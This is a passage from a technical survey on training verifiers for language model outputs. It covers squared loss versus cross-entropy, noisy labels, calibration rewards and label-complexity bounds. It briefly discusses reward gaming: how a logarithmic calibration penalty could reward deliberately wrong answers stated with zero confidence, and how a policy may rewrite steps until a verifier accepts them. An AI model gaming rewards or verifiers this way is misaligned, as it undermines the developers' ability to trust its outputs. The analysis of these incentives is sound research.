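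A low average loss can be misleading when correct responses are rare. Suppose that 2% of responses are correct and a verifier gives every response a score of 0.02. Its squared error is $0.02 \times 0.98^2 + 0.98 \times 0.02^2 = 0.0196$. The verifier is perfectly calibrated, but best-of-N with it picks a response at random. Another verifier might give 0.5 to every correct response and 0.2 to every incorrect one. Its squared error is 0.0442, more than twice as large, yet best-of-N would return a correct response whenever the sample contained one. It therefore helps to compare a verifier's squared error with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall share of correct responses and $p(1-p)$ is the error from giving every response the score $p$.

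### Scores for unfinished responses

The same derivation applies to a verifier that scores every token, like that of Cobbe and colleagues. The best score after $t$ tokens is the probability that the finished response will be correct, given the problem and the tokens so far. The remaining tokens come from the base policy, so the target, as Zhuang and colleagues show, is

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \Pr\left(c = 1 \mid x, y_{\le t}\right), \qquad \text{with } y_{>t} \text{ sampled from } \pi_0.$$

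Researchers in reinforcement learning call this a *value function*.

Such a score is a forecast of whether the base policy will finish correctly, so it can differ from a judgement of the text so far. In the problem about Jeff and Brad, the line "5x = 100" is right. If the base policy then finishes correctly 90% of the time, the best score after that line is 0.9. A weaker policy might wrongly continue with "x = 25" half the time, and the best score after the same line would then be about 0.5. A mistake lowers the best score only to the extent that the policy fails to correct it. Before the first token, the best score is the share of attempts at this problem that the policy gets right.

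Each new token can raise or lower the ideal score, but the next score equals the current one on average over the tokens that the base policy might write next. If the verifier can judge finished responses well, the scores of different responses should start out together and end near 0 or 1. Cobbe and colleagues show this pattern in a correct solution, where the verifier is unsure at first and gradually becomes more confident. They attribute the early doubt to the large share of incorrect solutions in the training data, which fits the derivation.

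Zhuang and colleagues chose different labels for their own verifier. Their method has a language model score its unfinished responses by inserting a special token, which reads the model's stored internal state. By default, the label for token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$c_t = 0.5 + (c - 0.5)\,\frac{t}{T},$$

which moves in a straight line from 0.5 to the final 0 or 1. The best score is still the average label, but that average now depends on length. Suppose that after 100 tokens a response has an 80% chance of ending correctly. If it will be 200 tokens long, its best score is 0.65, and if it will be 1,000 tokens long, its best score is 0.53. Keeping the highest-scoring unfinished responses would therefore favour short ones.

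In practice the two kinds of label gave fairly similar results. Zhuang and colleagues weighted the votes of 128 responses by verifier score and reached 83.3% on the 2024 AIME with sloping labels, compared with 81.4% with constant labels, which give every token the final label. In best-of-N, the verifier trained on constant labels picked shorter responses, averaging about 4,300 tokens against 5,400 for the one trained on sloping labels. The ideal target for constant labels has no separate length term, so this preference must have another source. Perhaps this policy's shorter responses are correct more often.

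### Labels flipped at random

A verifier trained on an imperfect checker's labels learns to predict the checker's verdicts. Suppose the checker's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) are the same for every kind of response. A response with probability $q$ of being correct then gets a label of 1 with probability

$$q(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{FPR} + Jq,$$

where $J$ is Youden's index, $1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$. This is what squared loss makes the verifier estimate.

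With a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%, $J$ is 0.85. A response with $q = 0.9$ has a target of 0.815, and one with $q = 0.2$ has a target of 0.22, so the gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.595. Their order stays the same as long as $J$ is positive. A verifier that reached its target exactly would therefore choose as well in best-of-N as one trained on clean labels. With limited data it would probably choose less well, because the same estimation error is more likely to change the order of two responses when their targets are closer. If $J$ is zero, the labels carry no information, and if it is negative, they reverse the order.

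However, the scores no longer give the probability of being correct. Huang and colleagues' rule-based checkers rejected 14% of correct responses. If those were a random selection, the target would be about $0.86q$, and a certainly correct response should score only 0.86. A developer who knows both error rates can recover $q$ by subtracting the false positive rate from the score and dividing the result by $J$.

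Fixed error rates are a strong assumption, since many of a checker's mistakes depend on the kind of answer it is checking. A checker might reject every wrong answer and accept every correct answer written in digits, but reject 60% of correct answers written in words. The verifier's target would then be 0.4 for an answer in words that is certainly correct, and 0.5 for an answer in digits that has an even chance of being correct. The verifier would learn to rank the answer that is less likely to be correct higher, and more labels from the same checker would not fix this.

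### From scores to verdicts

Some uses need a verdict, and an obvious rule is to accept any score of at least 0.5. When the truth is 0 or 1, a wrong verdict means that the score is at least 0.5 away from it, so the squared error on that response is at least 0.25. Averaging over all responses gives

$$\Pr(\text{wrong verdict}) \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\left[(v-c)^2\right],$$

where $c$ now stands for the oracle's judgement. A squared error of 0.01 thus allows at most 4% wrong verdicts. The factor of four cannot be improved in general. A verifier that gives exactly 0.5 to an incorrect 4% of responses, and a perfect score to the rest, has a squared error of 0.01 and makes 4% wrong verdicts.

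The bound covers correct and incorrect responses together, so it can be small even when the error rate on the rarer kind is very high. For the verifier that always outputs 0.02, the bound on wrong verdicts is 7.8%. The actual rate is only 2%, but these errors are all of the correct responses, so the false negative rate is 100%. Dividing the bound by the share of correct responses, $p$, gives a bound on the false negative rate, $4\,\mathbb{E}[(v-c)^2]/p$. When 2% of responses are correct, this is below 100% only if the mean squared error is below 0.005.

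A higher threshold gives a tighter bound on false positives. If the verifier accepts only scores of at least 0.9, every false positive has a squared error of at least 0.81, so the share of responses that are false positives is at most 1.23 times the average squared error. The corresponding factor for false negatives rises to 100. These bounds hold for the responses on which the error was measured, which usually come from the base policy.

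### Squared loss and cross-entropy

Cross-entropy leads to the same ideal score, because its expected value, $-q\log v - (1-q)\log(1-v)$, is also lowest at $v = q$. Statisticians call a loss with this property a *proper scoring rule*, and they call squared loss on a probability forecast the *Brier score*. Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that the two losses give identical predictions if the model can represent every possible function. A more limited model cannot avoid some errors, and the loss determines where they occur.

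A score that misses the true probability by 0.1 always adds 0.01 to the expected squared loss. Cross-entropy puts more weight on accuracy near 0 and 1, so the same miss adds 0.020 if the score is 0.4 and the truth is 0.5, but 0.081 if the score is 0.11 and the truth is 0.01. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) gives the general relation that the amount added to cross-entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the score and the true probability. A verifier with nearly the lowest possible cross-entropy must therefore also have nearly the lowest possible squared loss, but the reverse need not hold.

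The two losses differ most on confident mistakes, because squared loss cannot exceed 1 for scores between 0 and 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit.

The losses also differ in how quickly training corrects a mistake. For a classifier with $v = \sigma(z)$, the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with $z$, is

$$2(v-c)\,v(1-v) \;\text{ for squared loss,} \qquad v-c \;\text{ for cross-entropy.}$$

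For a response labelled correct with a score $v$ of 0.01, the gradient with respect to the logit is about −0.02 for squared loss and −0.99 for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy pushes the score up fifty times as hard because the squared-loss gradient has an extra factor $v(1-v)$, which is tiny when the score is close to 0 or 1. The stronger push helps if the label is right, but does more damage if the label is wrong and the score was right. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier computes its score as a linear function of a logit, without $\sigma$, so its squared-loss gradient doesn't have this extra factor.

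Wang and colleagues study how the training loss affects decisions. In their simplest setting, a learner predicts the penalty for each available option and picks the one with the lowest prediction. This resembles best-of-N with a verifier if the penalty is 1 for a wrong response and 0 for a correct one. They prove that cross-entropy needs far fewer examples than squared loss when the best choice almost never fails.

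Their counterexample for squared loss is easiest to follow with 10,000 examples. In the common situation, option A fails once in 80,000 tries and option B always costs 0.00125, so A is better. In a rare situation, which comes up about once in 10,000 examples, A fails half the time. The learner must choose between the true costs and a false set in which A costs 0.0025 in the common situation and 0 in the rare one.

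Suppose the rare situation comes up once and A happens to succeed, and A never fails in the common situation. The true costs then have a total squared error of 0.25 on option A, almost all of it from that single example. The false costs are off by 0.0025 on each of the other 9,999 examples, for a total squared error of 0.06. Minimising squared loss therefore selects the false costs, and the learner picks B almost every time. Under cross-entropy, the totals are about 0.8 for the true costs and 25 for the false ones, so the learner picks A. Wang and colleagues show that squared loss leads to this mistake with a probability of at least 10%.

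This advantage of cross-entropy depends on the best available choice nearly always succeeding, which can be true even when successes are rare in the training data. Wang and colleagues note that a similar bound holds when even the best policy nearly always fails, but it matters less because all policies then do about equally badly.

Ayoub and colleagues tested this case with a standard control problem, in which a car with a weak engine has to reach the top of a hill. A policy that acted at random supplied up to 30,000 attempts, of which exactly 1, 5 or 30 succeeded. The learner then predicted the cost of each action and chose the action with the lowest predicted cost. Cross-entropy led to a much lower failure rate than squared loss at all three numbers of successes, and found a nearly optimal policy from a single success. Squared loss improved as the number of successes grew.

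Part of the gap may come from the optimiser, since squared loss through a sigmoid can trap it in a poor solution, as Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge. Their method also trains on its own earlier predictions, whereas a verifier trains directly on labels. With deep networks, cross-entropy did better than squared loss on one of two Atari games and about as well on the other.

For verifiers, the measured differences are smaller, and in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments they were negligible. Damani and colleagues trained pairs of 7-billion-parameter classifiers, one with each loss, to predict whether another model's answers were correct. They trained one pair on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and another on mathematics problems. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, with 0.5 for random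 guessing. The calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the share of correct answers, computed over ten ranges of scores.

| Training data | Test data | Loss | Ranking | Squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Cross-entropy | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Squared | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| HotpotQA | Other subjects | Cross-entropy | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
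| HotpotQA | Other subjects | Squared | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Cross-entropy | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Squared | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Other subjects | Cross-entropy | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | Other subjects | Squared | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The two losses are nearly tied on familiar questions, as expected if large models are flexible enough to come close to the ideal scores, which are the same for both losses. On unfamiliar questions, each loss gives the lower squared error once, so neither is clearly better. Squared error depends much more on the choice of problems than on the choice of loss. The model answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so a constant score of 0.63 would have a squared error of 0.233, and the classifiers' 0.22 is barely better. On mathematics, the best constant score would have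 a squared error of 0.198, compared with the classifiers' 0.15.

### Squared error and extreme ratings

The derivation shows that when the reward is negative squared error, the best rating for a response with $q = 0.7$ is 7, not 10. Garg and colleagues avoided squared error on the grounds that it often pushes ratings to the extremes, but this is wrong as a claim about the ideal rating.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching result for models that state their confidence as a percentage. Its loss averages the squared error over all the percentages the model might state, weighted by the model's probability of stating each one. The loss is lowest when the model always states the percentage closest to the true probability. The model then puts all its probability on one percentage, which is extreme only if the true probability is. Training does not always get close to this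 minimum. On HotpotQA, it reduced calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model.

Garg and colleagues don't report comparing the two rewards, so the reason for their remark is unclear. Their verifier may have overfitted, since their mathematics data contained only 3,634 examples from 628 questions. Once a model has memorised the labels, extreme ratings score best under any proper scoring rule.

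GRPO could also push ratings towards 0 or 1. With squared error, a rating settles at $q$ because labels further from the rating move it more. Suppose again that $q = 0.7$ and the verifier's rating is currently 0.7. Correct responses raise the rating more often, but each incorrect one lowers it by more, so the two effects cancel. In GRPO, however, all the ratings in a group are for the same responses and so have the same labels. If those ratings are also close together, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards makes every group move the rating by about the same amount. The more frequent label then determines the overall direction, and the rating drifts towards 1. This would also happen with a logarithmic reward, so it is no reason to prefer either reward.

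The reward that Garg and colleagues chose has more extreme ideal ratings than squared error. Because of how they convert ratings into probabilities, the ideal rating is 8.75 for a response with $q = 0.8$, 1.25 for one with $q = 0.2$, and 0 for any response with $q$ below 0.1. At one stage of training, however, their verifier's ratings clustered around 5. They suspected that the problems were too hard for the token limit. The ratings are consistent with this, since a rating near 5 is best for a verifier that assigns both verdicts equal probability.

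### Rewarding a policy for accurate confidence

A policy can also learn to estimate its own chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues train a language model to give an answer and a confidence $\hat q$, with the reward

$$c - (\hat q - c)^2.$$

Rewarding calibration could lead a model to deliberately give a wrong answer and state a confidence of zero, which is a perfect forecast. Under this reward, the model gains nothing by doing so. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

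Damani and colleagues warn that a logarithmic penalty lacks this property because it is unbounded. With $\hat q = p$, the expected reward would be $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$. This is about −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being correct, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0. The wrong answer would have the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below about 0.65.

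In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary GRPO can do much worse when the confidence reward uses cross-entropy. They compute separate advantages for the solution and the confidence statement, so the confidence reward no longer affects how the model solves the problem, which removes the direct incentive to answer wrongly.

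A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the Brier-score reward answered 62.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 63.0% when trained on correctness alone, and its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On mathematics, accuracy was 72.7% instead of 72.9%, and calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. Calibration also improved on unfamiliar subjects, though calibration error there remained above 0.2.

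Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from lower confidence overall, and only a small part from better separating right answers from wrong ones. The model trained on correctness alone had a squared error of 0.37, about what it would get by always stating 100% confidence. Always stating 63% confidence would have reduced the error to 0.233, and training with the new reward reduced it to 0.21. On mathematics, the new model's confidence ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 67% of the time, compared with 78% for the separate classifiers.

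## How accuracy depends on the number of labels

A verifier trained with squared loss would reach the ideal score if it had unlimited labels. With a limited number, training can pick a verifier that fits its examples partly by luck. Learning theory limits how much of the fit can be due to luck, and the simplest results assume that training picks from a fixed list of candidates.

### Two rates for a finite list of candidates

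Suppose there are $|\mathcal{R}|$ candidate verifiers, each of which either accepts or rejects any given response. Training picks the one that disagrees with the fewest of $n$ labels, each for an independently drawn problem and response.

If the labels are clean and one candidate is always right, a single disagreement is enough to discard any other. A candidate that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of responses survives $n$ labels with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The chance that at least one such candidate survives is at most $|\mathcal{R}|$ times as large. Setting this to $\delta$, the risk of failure one is willing to accept, gives

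$$n = \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}| + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

with natural logarithms. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prove this bound for verifiers. With $2^{1000}$ candidates and 99% confidence, the two logarithms are 693 and 4.6, so guaranteeing 1% error takes about 70,000 labels. The guaranteed error falls in proportion to $\log|\mathcal{R}|/n$. Going from $2^{1000}$ candidates to $2^{2000}$ only doubles the labels needed, and going from 99% to 99.99% confidence adds just 460.

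If no candidate is exactly right, or if some labels are wrong, even the best candidate disagrees with some of the labels. Training then has to compare error rates, which takes more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a candidate's measured error rate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and covering the whole list requires

$$n = \frac{\log(2|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

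For the same list and confidence, estimating every candidate's error to within one percentage point takes about 3.5 million labels, fifty times as many as before. The candidate with the lowest measured error then has a true error within two points of the best candidate's. This gap shrinks with the square root of $\log|\mathcal{R}|/n$, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

The transition between the two cases is gradual. If the best candidate is wrong on a share $\Delta$ of the labels, a standard refinement gives a gap of order $\sqrt{\Delta \log|\mathcal{R}|/n} + \log|\mathcal{R}|/n$. With 70,000 labels and $\Delta$ at 1%, both terms are about one percentage point, so a few wrong labels do little harm. They matter more as $n$ grows, because the first term shrinks more slowly than the second.

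*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ as the number of parameters, since a network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most $2^{32N}$ verifiers. By the first formula, a 6-billion-parameter verifier would then need about 13 trillion labels to guarantee 1% error, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had 750,000. The bounds are therefore far too pessimistic for estimating how many labels a large network needs. They are more useful for showing what makes learning harder, such as wrong labels or a stricter definition of success.

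### An accuracy theorem for squared loss

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove a bound for verifiers trained with squared loss. Each label carries more than one bit because it counts the tokens that remain once the response has reached the right answer. For a response of $H$ tokens, the count ranges from 0, if the response never reaches the answer, to about $H$, if it does so immediately. The theorem is about this count, although the paper describes the verifier as predicting 0/1 correctness. In a toy experiment, the researchers train the language model GPT2-xl to classify responses into the $H+1$ possible counts.

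The theorem assumes that the true count $r$ is one of the candidates in $\mathcal{R}$ and that training uses one response to each of $n$ independently drawn problems. The labels may contain normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is at most of order $H$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor in $\delta$, every verifier $\hat r$ in a set selected by training satisfies

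$$\mathbb{E}\,|r - \hat r| = O\!\left(\frac{H \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

where the average is over new problems and responses from the base policy.

The proof starts with the least-squares fit, the candidate with the smallest squared error on the labels. By a standard result, the mean squared difference between this fit and the true count on the training responses is at most $E = 8\sigma^2 L/n$, where $L = \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)$.

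Training then keeps every candidate whose mean squared difference from the fit is at most $E$. The true count is one of them. Because $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$, the mean squared difference between any other kept candidate and the true count is at most $4E$.

The next step is to round each surviving candidate's predictions to whole numbers. If a prediction is less than half a token from the true count, rounding makes it correct. If it misses by $m \ge \tfrac12$, rounding adds at most another half, so the new error is at most $2m$, which is at most $4m^2$. Since the mean squared error on the training responses was at most $4E$ before rounding, the mean absolute error after rounding is at most $16E$. Without rounding, the same bound would give only $2\sqrt{E}$ for the absolute error, which is the slower rate.

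The last step carries the result over to new responses with Bernstein's inequality, which is tighter than Hoeffding's when the quantity being averaged has a small variance. Let $\mu$ be a candidate's expected absolute error. No single error exceeds $H$, so the variance is at most $H\mu$. Leaving out constants and a further term of order $HL/n$, the inequality gives

$$\mu \le 16E + \sqrt{\frac{H\mu L}{n}}.$$

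The square root is at most $\tfrac12(\mu + HL/n)$, so $\mu \le 32E + HL/n$. Since $E$ is proportional to $\sigma^2L/n$, this bound is of order $(H+\sigma^2)L/n$.

If the labels are exact, a much shorter proof works. By the argument for clean labels, a candidate that matches all $n$ counts is wrong on at most a fraction $L/n$ of new responses, and each mistake is at most $H$ tokens. Noisy labels need the longer proof, which shows that noise does not always cause the slower rate. However, the proof allows only mild noise. A wrong answer key can change a count from 0 to nearly $H$, which is very different from a normally distributed error.

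With $2^{1000}$ candidates, 70,000 labels and responses of 4,500 tokens, the bound is about 45 tokens, ignoring constants. This does not guarantee accurate verdicts on whether a response is correct, because a verdict can be wrong when the count is off by a single token, for instance if the response reaches the answer only at its last token. For exact labels, the simple argument gives a better guarantee, limiting wrong verdicts to 1%.

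Setlur and colleagues also give a version with 0/1 loss, which is 1 for any wrong count, however large the error. This removes the factor $H$, but the labeller has to find where the answer first appears. A response counts as correct from that token onwards, so the labeller can find the token by binary search. This takes about $\log_2 H$ checks per response, or 13 for 4,500 tokens, so labelling 70,000 responses would take 910,000 checks. With $n$ checks in total, the share of wrong counts is of order $\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)\log H/n$, up to further logarithmic factors.

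### Verifiers for step-by-step reasoning

Balcan and colleagues study process verifiers, which output yes or no after each step of a solution to indicate whether the step is valid. A verifier accepts the solution if every output is yes. Otherwise, the first no marks the first faulty step. The number of examples the verifier needs depends on what is required of it. The table omits the dependence on $\delta$.

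| Goal | Training data | Guarantee | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple verification | Random solutions, with the first faulty step marked | Right on a share $1-\varepsilon$ of solutions from the same source | $\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\varepsilon$ |
| Trustable verification, few correct solutions | All correct solutions to each training problem | On a share $1-\varepsilon$ of problems, accepts every correct solution and no faulty one | $\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\varepsilon$ |
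| Trustable verification, many correct solutions | One random correct solution to each training problem | On a share $1-\varepsilon$ of problems, accepts at least a share $1-\eta$ of correct solutions and no faulty one | $\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/(\eta\varepsilon)$ |

Simple verification has the same bound as before, although each label again carries more than one bit, since it identifies the first faulty step. For an infinite class of verifiers, Balcan and colleagues replace $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ with $d \log T$. Here $T$ is the largest number of steps, and $d$ is the class's *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that its verifiers can label in every possible way. The number of labels needed therefore grows only slowly as solutions get longer.

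This guarantee covers only solutions from the same distribution as the training data. If the verifier marks the fourth step of a model's solution as wrong, the model may rewrite that step until the verifier accepts the solution. The verifier's feedback therefore shifts the distribution of solutions away from the one it was trained on.

Trustable verification covers every possible solution, whatever its source, as long as the problems come from the same distribution as in training. A *gold standard*, such as a trusted solver, supplies the correct solutions. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner receives them all, it can identify faults itself by treating any departure from those solutions as a fault. A single training problem then tests a candidate verifier against every possible first mistake. This assumes a finite set of possible steps, and the verifier will reject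 valid solutions that the gold standard omits.

If each problem has only one listed solution, a verifier that catches every fault at the step where it occurs can also be used to write the solution, by trying possible next steps until the verifier accepts one and repeating this for each step. Learning to verify in this strict sense is then equivalent to learning to solve the problems, provided the number of possible steps is small. A verifier that only has to reject faulty solutions once they are complete can be much easier to run than a solver. For example, checking whether given true-or-false values satisfy a set of logical conditions is quick, but finding such values can be very hard.

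The last goal in the table is much harder to meet. The learner sees one correct solution per problem, out of possibly very many, and no faulty ones. Balcan and colleagues' algorithm keeps every candidate that accepts all the examples, and accepts a new solution only if every remaining candidate does. Since the true verifier is among them, the algorithm never accepts a faulty solution. But the number of examples it needs grows with $|\mathcal{R}|$ rather than with its logarithm, so no real dataset would be large enough for $2^{1000}$ candidates.

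They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general. For example, a single problem might have possible solutions that fall into 1,000 groups of equal size, with every solution correct except those in one unknown group. Candidate 1 rejects only group 1, candidate 2 rejects only group 2, and so on. After 250 correct examples, at least 750 groups remain unseen, and any of them could be the faulty one. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions must accept some from about 250 unseen groups, so it has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting a faulty solution. If the learner must choose one of the 1,000 candidates, it needs a number of examples proportional to $|\mathcal{R}|$, even if it only has to reject every faulty solution.

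The difficulty comes from requiring zero false positives. In this example, a verifier that accepted everything would be wrong on only one solution in 1,000 if all solutions were equally likely. But it would be wrong far more often if a policy had learned to produce solutions from the faulty group.

The lower bound does not apply to some classes. Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules of inference and each candidate allows a different subset of them, which again gives $2^{1000}$ candidates. If the learner accepts only the rules it has seen in correct solutions, the number of examples it needs grows with the number of rules. This works because accepting only what two candidates both accept always gives a candidate in the class.

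*Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies an online version of the problem, in which the learner predicts where each new solution first goes wrong and receives expert feedback on the steps.

### Learning from correct examples only

Producing one correct response to each new problem is an easier task, and correct examples are enough to learn it. Joshi and colleagues analyse this task assuming that the rule for correctness belongs to a known list $\mathcal{R}$. The learner sees one correct response per training problem and is never told whether its own responses are correct.

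A learner that picks any rule accepting all the examples, and then gives a response which that rule accepts, can fail however many examples it sees. Suppose every question has two possible responses, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules. The first accepts only 0 and the second accepts both. If the first rule is the true one, every example is a 0, which fits both rules, so the learner may keep choosing the second rule and answering 1. Joshi and colleagues show that training a policy to make the examples as probable as possible can fail in the same way, because it doesn't constrain the policy's responses to unseen questions.

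Another approach is to give the response that the largest number of surviving rules accept. Each mistake then eliminates at least one rule, so this method makes at most $|\mathcal{R}|-1$ mistakes. On some lists, it makes nearly half that many.

Joshi and colleagues improve on this by giving each rule a weight, starting at 1. The learner gives the response that has the largest total weight of rules accepting it, and then sees a correct example. It sets the weight of every rule that rejects the example to zero. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the example but rejects the learner's own response, even though it does not know whether that response was wrong.

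The total weight never rises. The learner chose its response because the rules accepting it had at least as much weight as those accepting the example, so doubling adds no more weight than is removed. The true rule's weight doubles every time the learner makes a mistake, so after $M$ mistakes it is at least $2^M$. It cannot exceed the starting total, $|\mathcal{R}|$. With $2^{1000}$ rules, the learner therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes on any sequence of problems. For randomly drawn problems, this gives an error rate of order $\log|\mathcal{R}|/n$.

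Balcan and colleagues' lower bound does not contradict this, because a verifier has to judge whatever response it receives, while a learner that needs only one safe response can avoid the doubtful ones. In the example with 1,000 groups, the learner can repeat a solution it has already seen.

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) point out in *Entropy Regularization* that the weighting method is impractical for large networks because it keeps a separate weight for each rule. They propose ordinary training with an added penalty that discourages the policy from spreading its probability over many responses. This needs little extra computation. Their guarantee has the slower rate, with the number of examples proportional to $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon^2$. That number also grows with $1/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is here the smallest nonzero probability that any policy in the class gives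 to a response. This probability is tiny for responses of thousands of tokens, so the guarantee has little practical use, although they report that the penalty improved accuracy in mathematics and programming.

### Choosing which responses to label

Sampling responses is usually much cheaper than having experts judge them, so a developer might generate many and label only the most informative. In the simplest case, a response is correct if a single feature exceeds an unknown threshold. The developer can sort the responses by this feature and label the middle one, which rules out half of the possible thresholds, then repeat this on the remaining half. Seven labels narrow the threshold to a range containing less than 1% of the responses. Labelling at random takes hundreds of labels to do the same with 99% confidence.

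Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, extends the idea to verifiers that compute a weighted sum of $d$ features and accept a response if the sum is positive. If some such verifier is exactly right and the labels are clean, choosing what to label requires

$$O\!\left(d \log^3 d \,\log\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}\right)$$

labels, whereas random labelling requires a number of order $d/\varepsilon$. Cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the cost of random labelling by ten but adds only a fixed amount to the cost of chosen labels.

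The factor $\log^3 d$ matters at ordinary error rates. With 512 features, 1% error and 99% confidence, the bound for chosen labels is about 1.9 million labels, ignoring constants, while $d/\varepsilon$ is 51,200. Choosing labels has an advantage only at errors below roughly 0.02%. These figures are rough because the constants are unknown and an upper bound can overstate how many labels the method needs.

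Only the direction of a response's feature vector affects the verdict, and the result requires two conditions on how these vectors are distributed. First, sampling must eventually produce a response whose vector points close to any given direction or its opposite. Second, no hyperplane through the origin may contain a positive share of the responses. Sharma notes that text fails the second condition under any fixed representation, because there are only countably many strings. The theory can still hold when the responses to be labelled fail this condition, but not when the responses used to measure the error do.

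Using fewer labels can require an enormous number of unlabelled responses. In Sharma's method, this number grows exponentially with $d$, even when all directions are equally likely. For any fixed limit on the number of unlabelled responses, there are distributions where choosing which responses to label is no better than labelling at random in how the number of labels needed depends on $\varepsilon$.

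Some verifiers take many labels to learn, no matter which responses one labels. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) describes a case where one response makes up half of all samples and is always correct. The other half is spread evenly over, say, 1,000 responses, each of which is correct or incorrect independently of the rest. Labelling the common response is enough to find a correct response. But labelling 500 of the rare responses reveals nothing about the other 500, and guessing on those gives an expected error of 12.5% over all samples.

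Choosing which records to label helped modestly in a small experiment in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of failures in systems where people work with AI controllers. The model had to identify the source of a failure, which is different from judging correctness. It reached a score of 0.65 after 300 labels when the records it was least certain about were labelled, and after 400 when records were chosen at random. The score levelled off near 0.66.

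### A hundred responses to one problem

All the bounds except the online guarantees assume that examples are independent. Cobbe and colleagues' 750,000 labels are not independent, because they come from 100 responses to each of about 7,500 problems. Responses to the same problem share its wording, difficulty and answer key, so a verifier that misjudges one is likely to misjudge others.

Survey statisticians deal with similar data when they interview several members of each household. If every problem has $m$ responses and the verifier's errors on two responses to the same problem have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ labels estimate its error rate about as precisely as

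$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent labels. With $m = 100$ and a correlation of 0.1, the 750,000 labels are worth about 69,000. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 15,000, and with a correlation of 1 just 7,500, the number of problems.

The loss can be especially severe when labels are based on the final answer. A verifier that has memorised the answer 80 for the problem about Jeff and Brad can label all 100 responses correctly without checking any reasoning. It could fit the entire training set by memorising 7,500 answers and still be useless on new problems. More responses to the same problems would never reveal the memorisation, but a new problem probably would.

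The first formula is safe to apply if each problem, with all its responses, counts as one example. With $2^{1000}$ candidates and 7,500 problems, a candidate that fits every label is then guaranteed to make at least one mistake on no more than 9.3% of new sets of 100 responses. Wrongly treating the 750,000 labels as independent would give a bound of 0.09% on the error per response. The true error per response could be close to 9.3% if the verifier's mistakes are concentrated in a few problems.

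Further responses to the same problem are still useful because they contain different mistakes, and because the problem's difficulty can't explain the differences between a correct response and an incorrect one. Labelling them also costs very little if a program does it. But if experts do the labelling and problems are plentiful, labelling one response to each of 100 problems will usually improve the verifier's accuracy more than labelling 100 responses to one problem.

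### Experiments with training-set size

Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training problems and compared the verifier's choice among 100 responses with a single answer from a fine-tuned model. On small training sets the verifier did not help. They suggest that it learned to recognise the right answers to its training problems before it learned anything general about correct reasoning. With enough problems, the verifier improved results greatly, and it gained more from additional data than fine-tuning alone did.

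The 175-billion-parameter verifiers began to help with smaller training sets than the 6-billion-parameter ones. One would expect the opposite from the number of candidate verifiers alone, since a larger network can represent far more of them. The larger verifiers probably needed fewer labels because pretraining had already given them better features for judging solutions. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the larger verifiers also had larger generators. The results for the largest verifier also come from a single run.

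In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example of how useful features reduce the need for labels. They trained a small language model to write strings of matched brackets, then collected 441 strings in which it had just made an error and 441 correct strings of similar lengths. Their verifier was a single linear layer that took the model's internal representation of a string as input. They trained it on 792 of these strings and tested it on the other 90. Over ten repetitions, it classified an average of 93% of the test strings correctly, with a standard error of 3.9 points.

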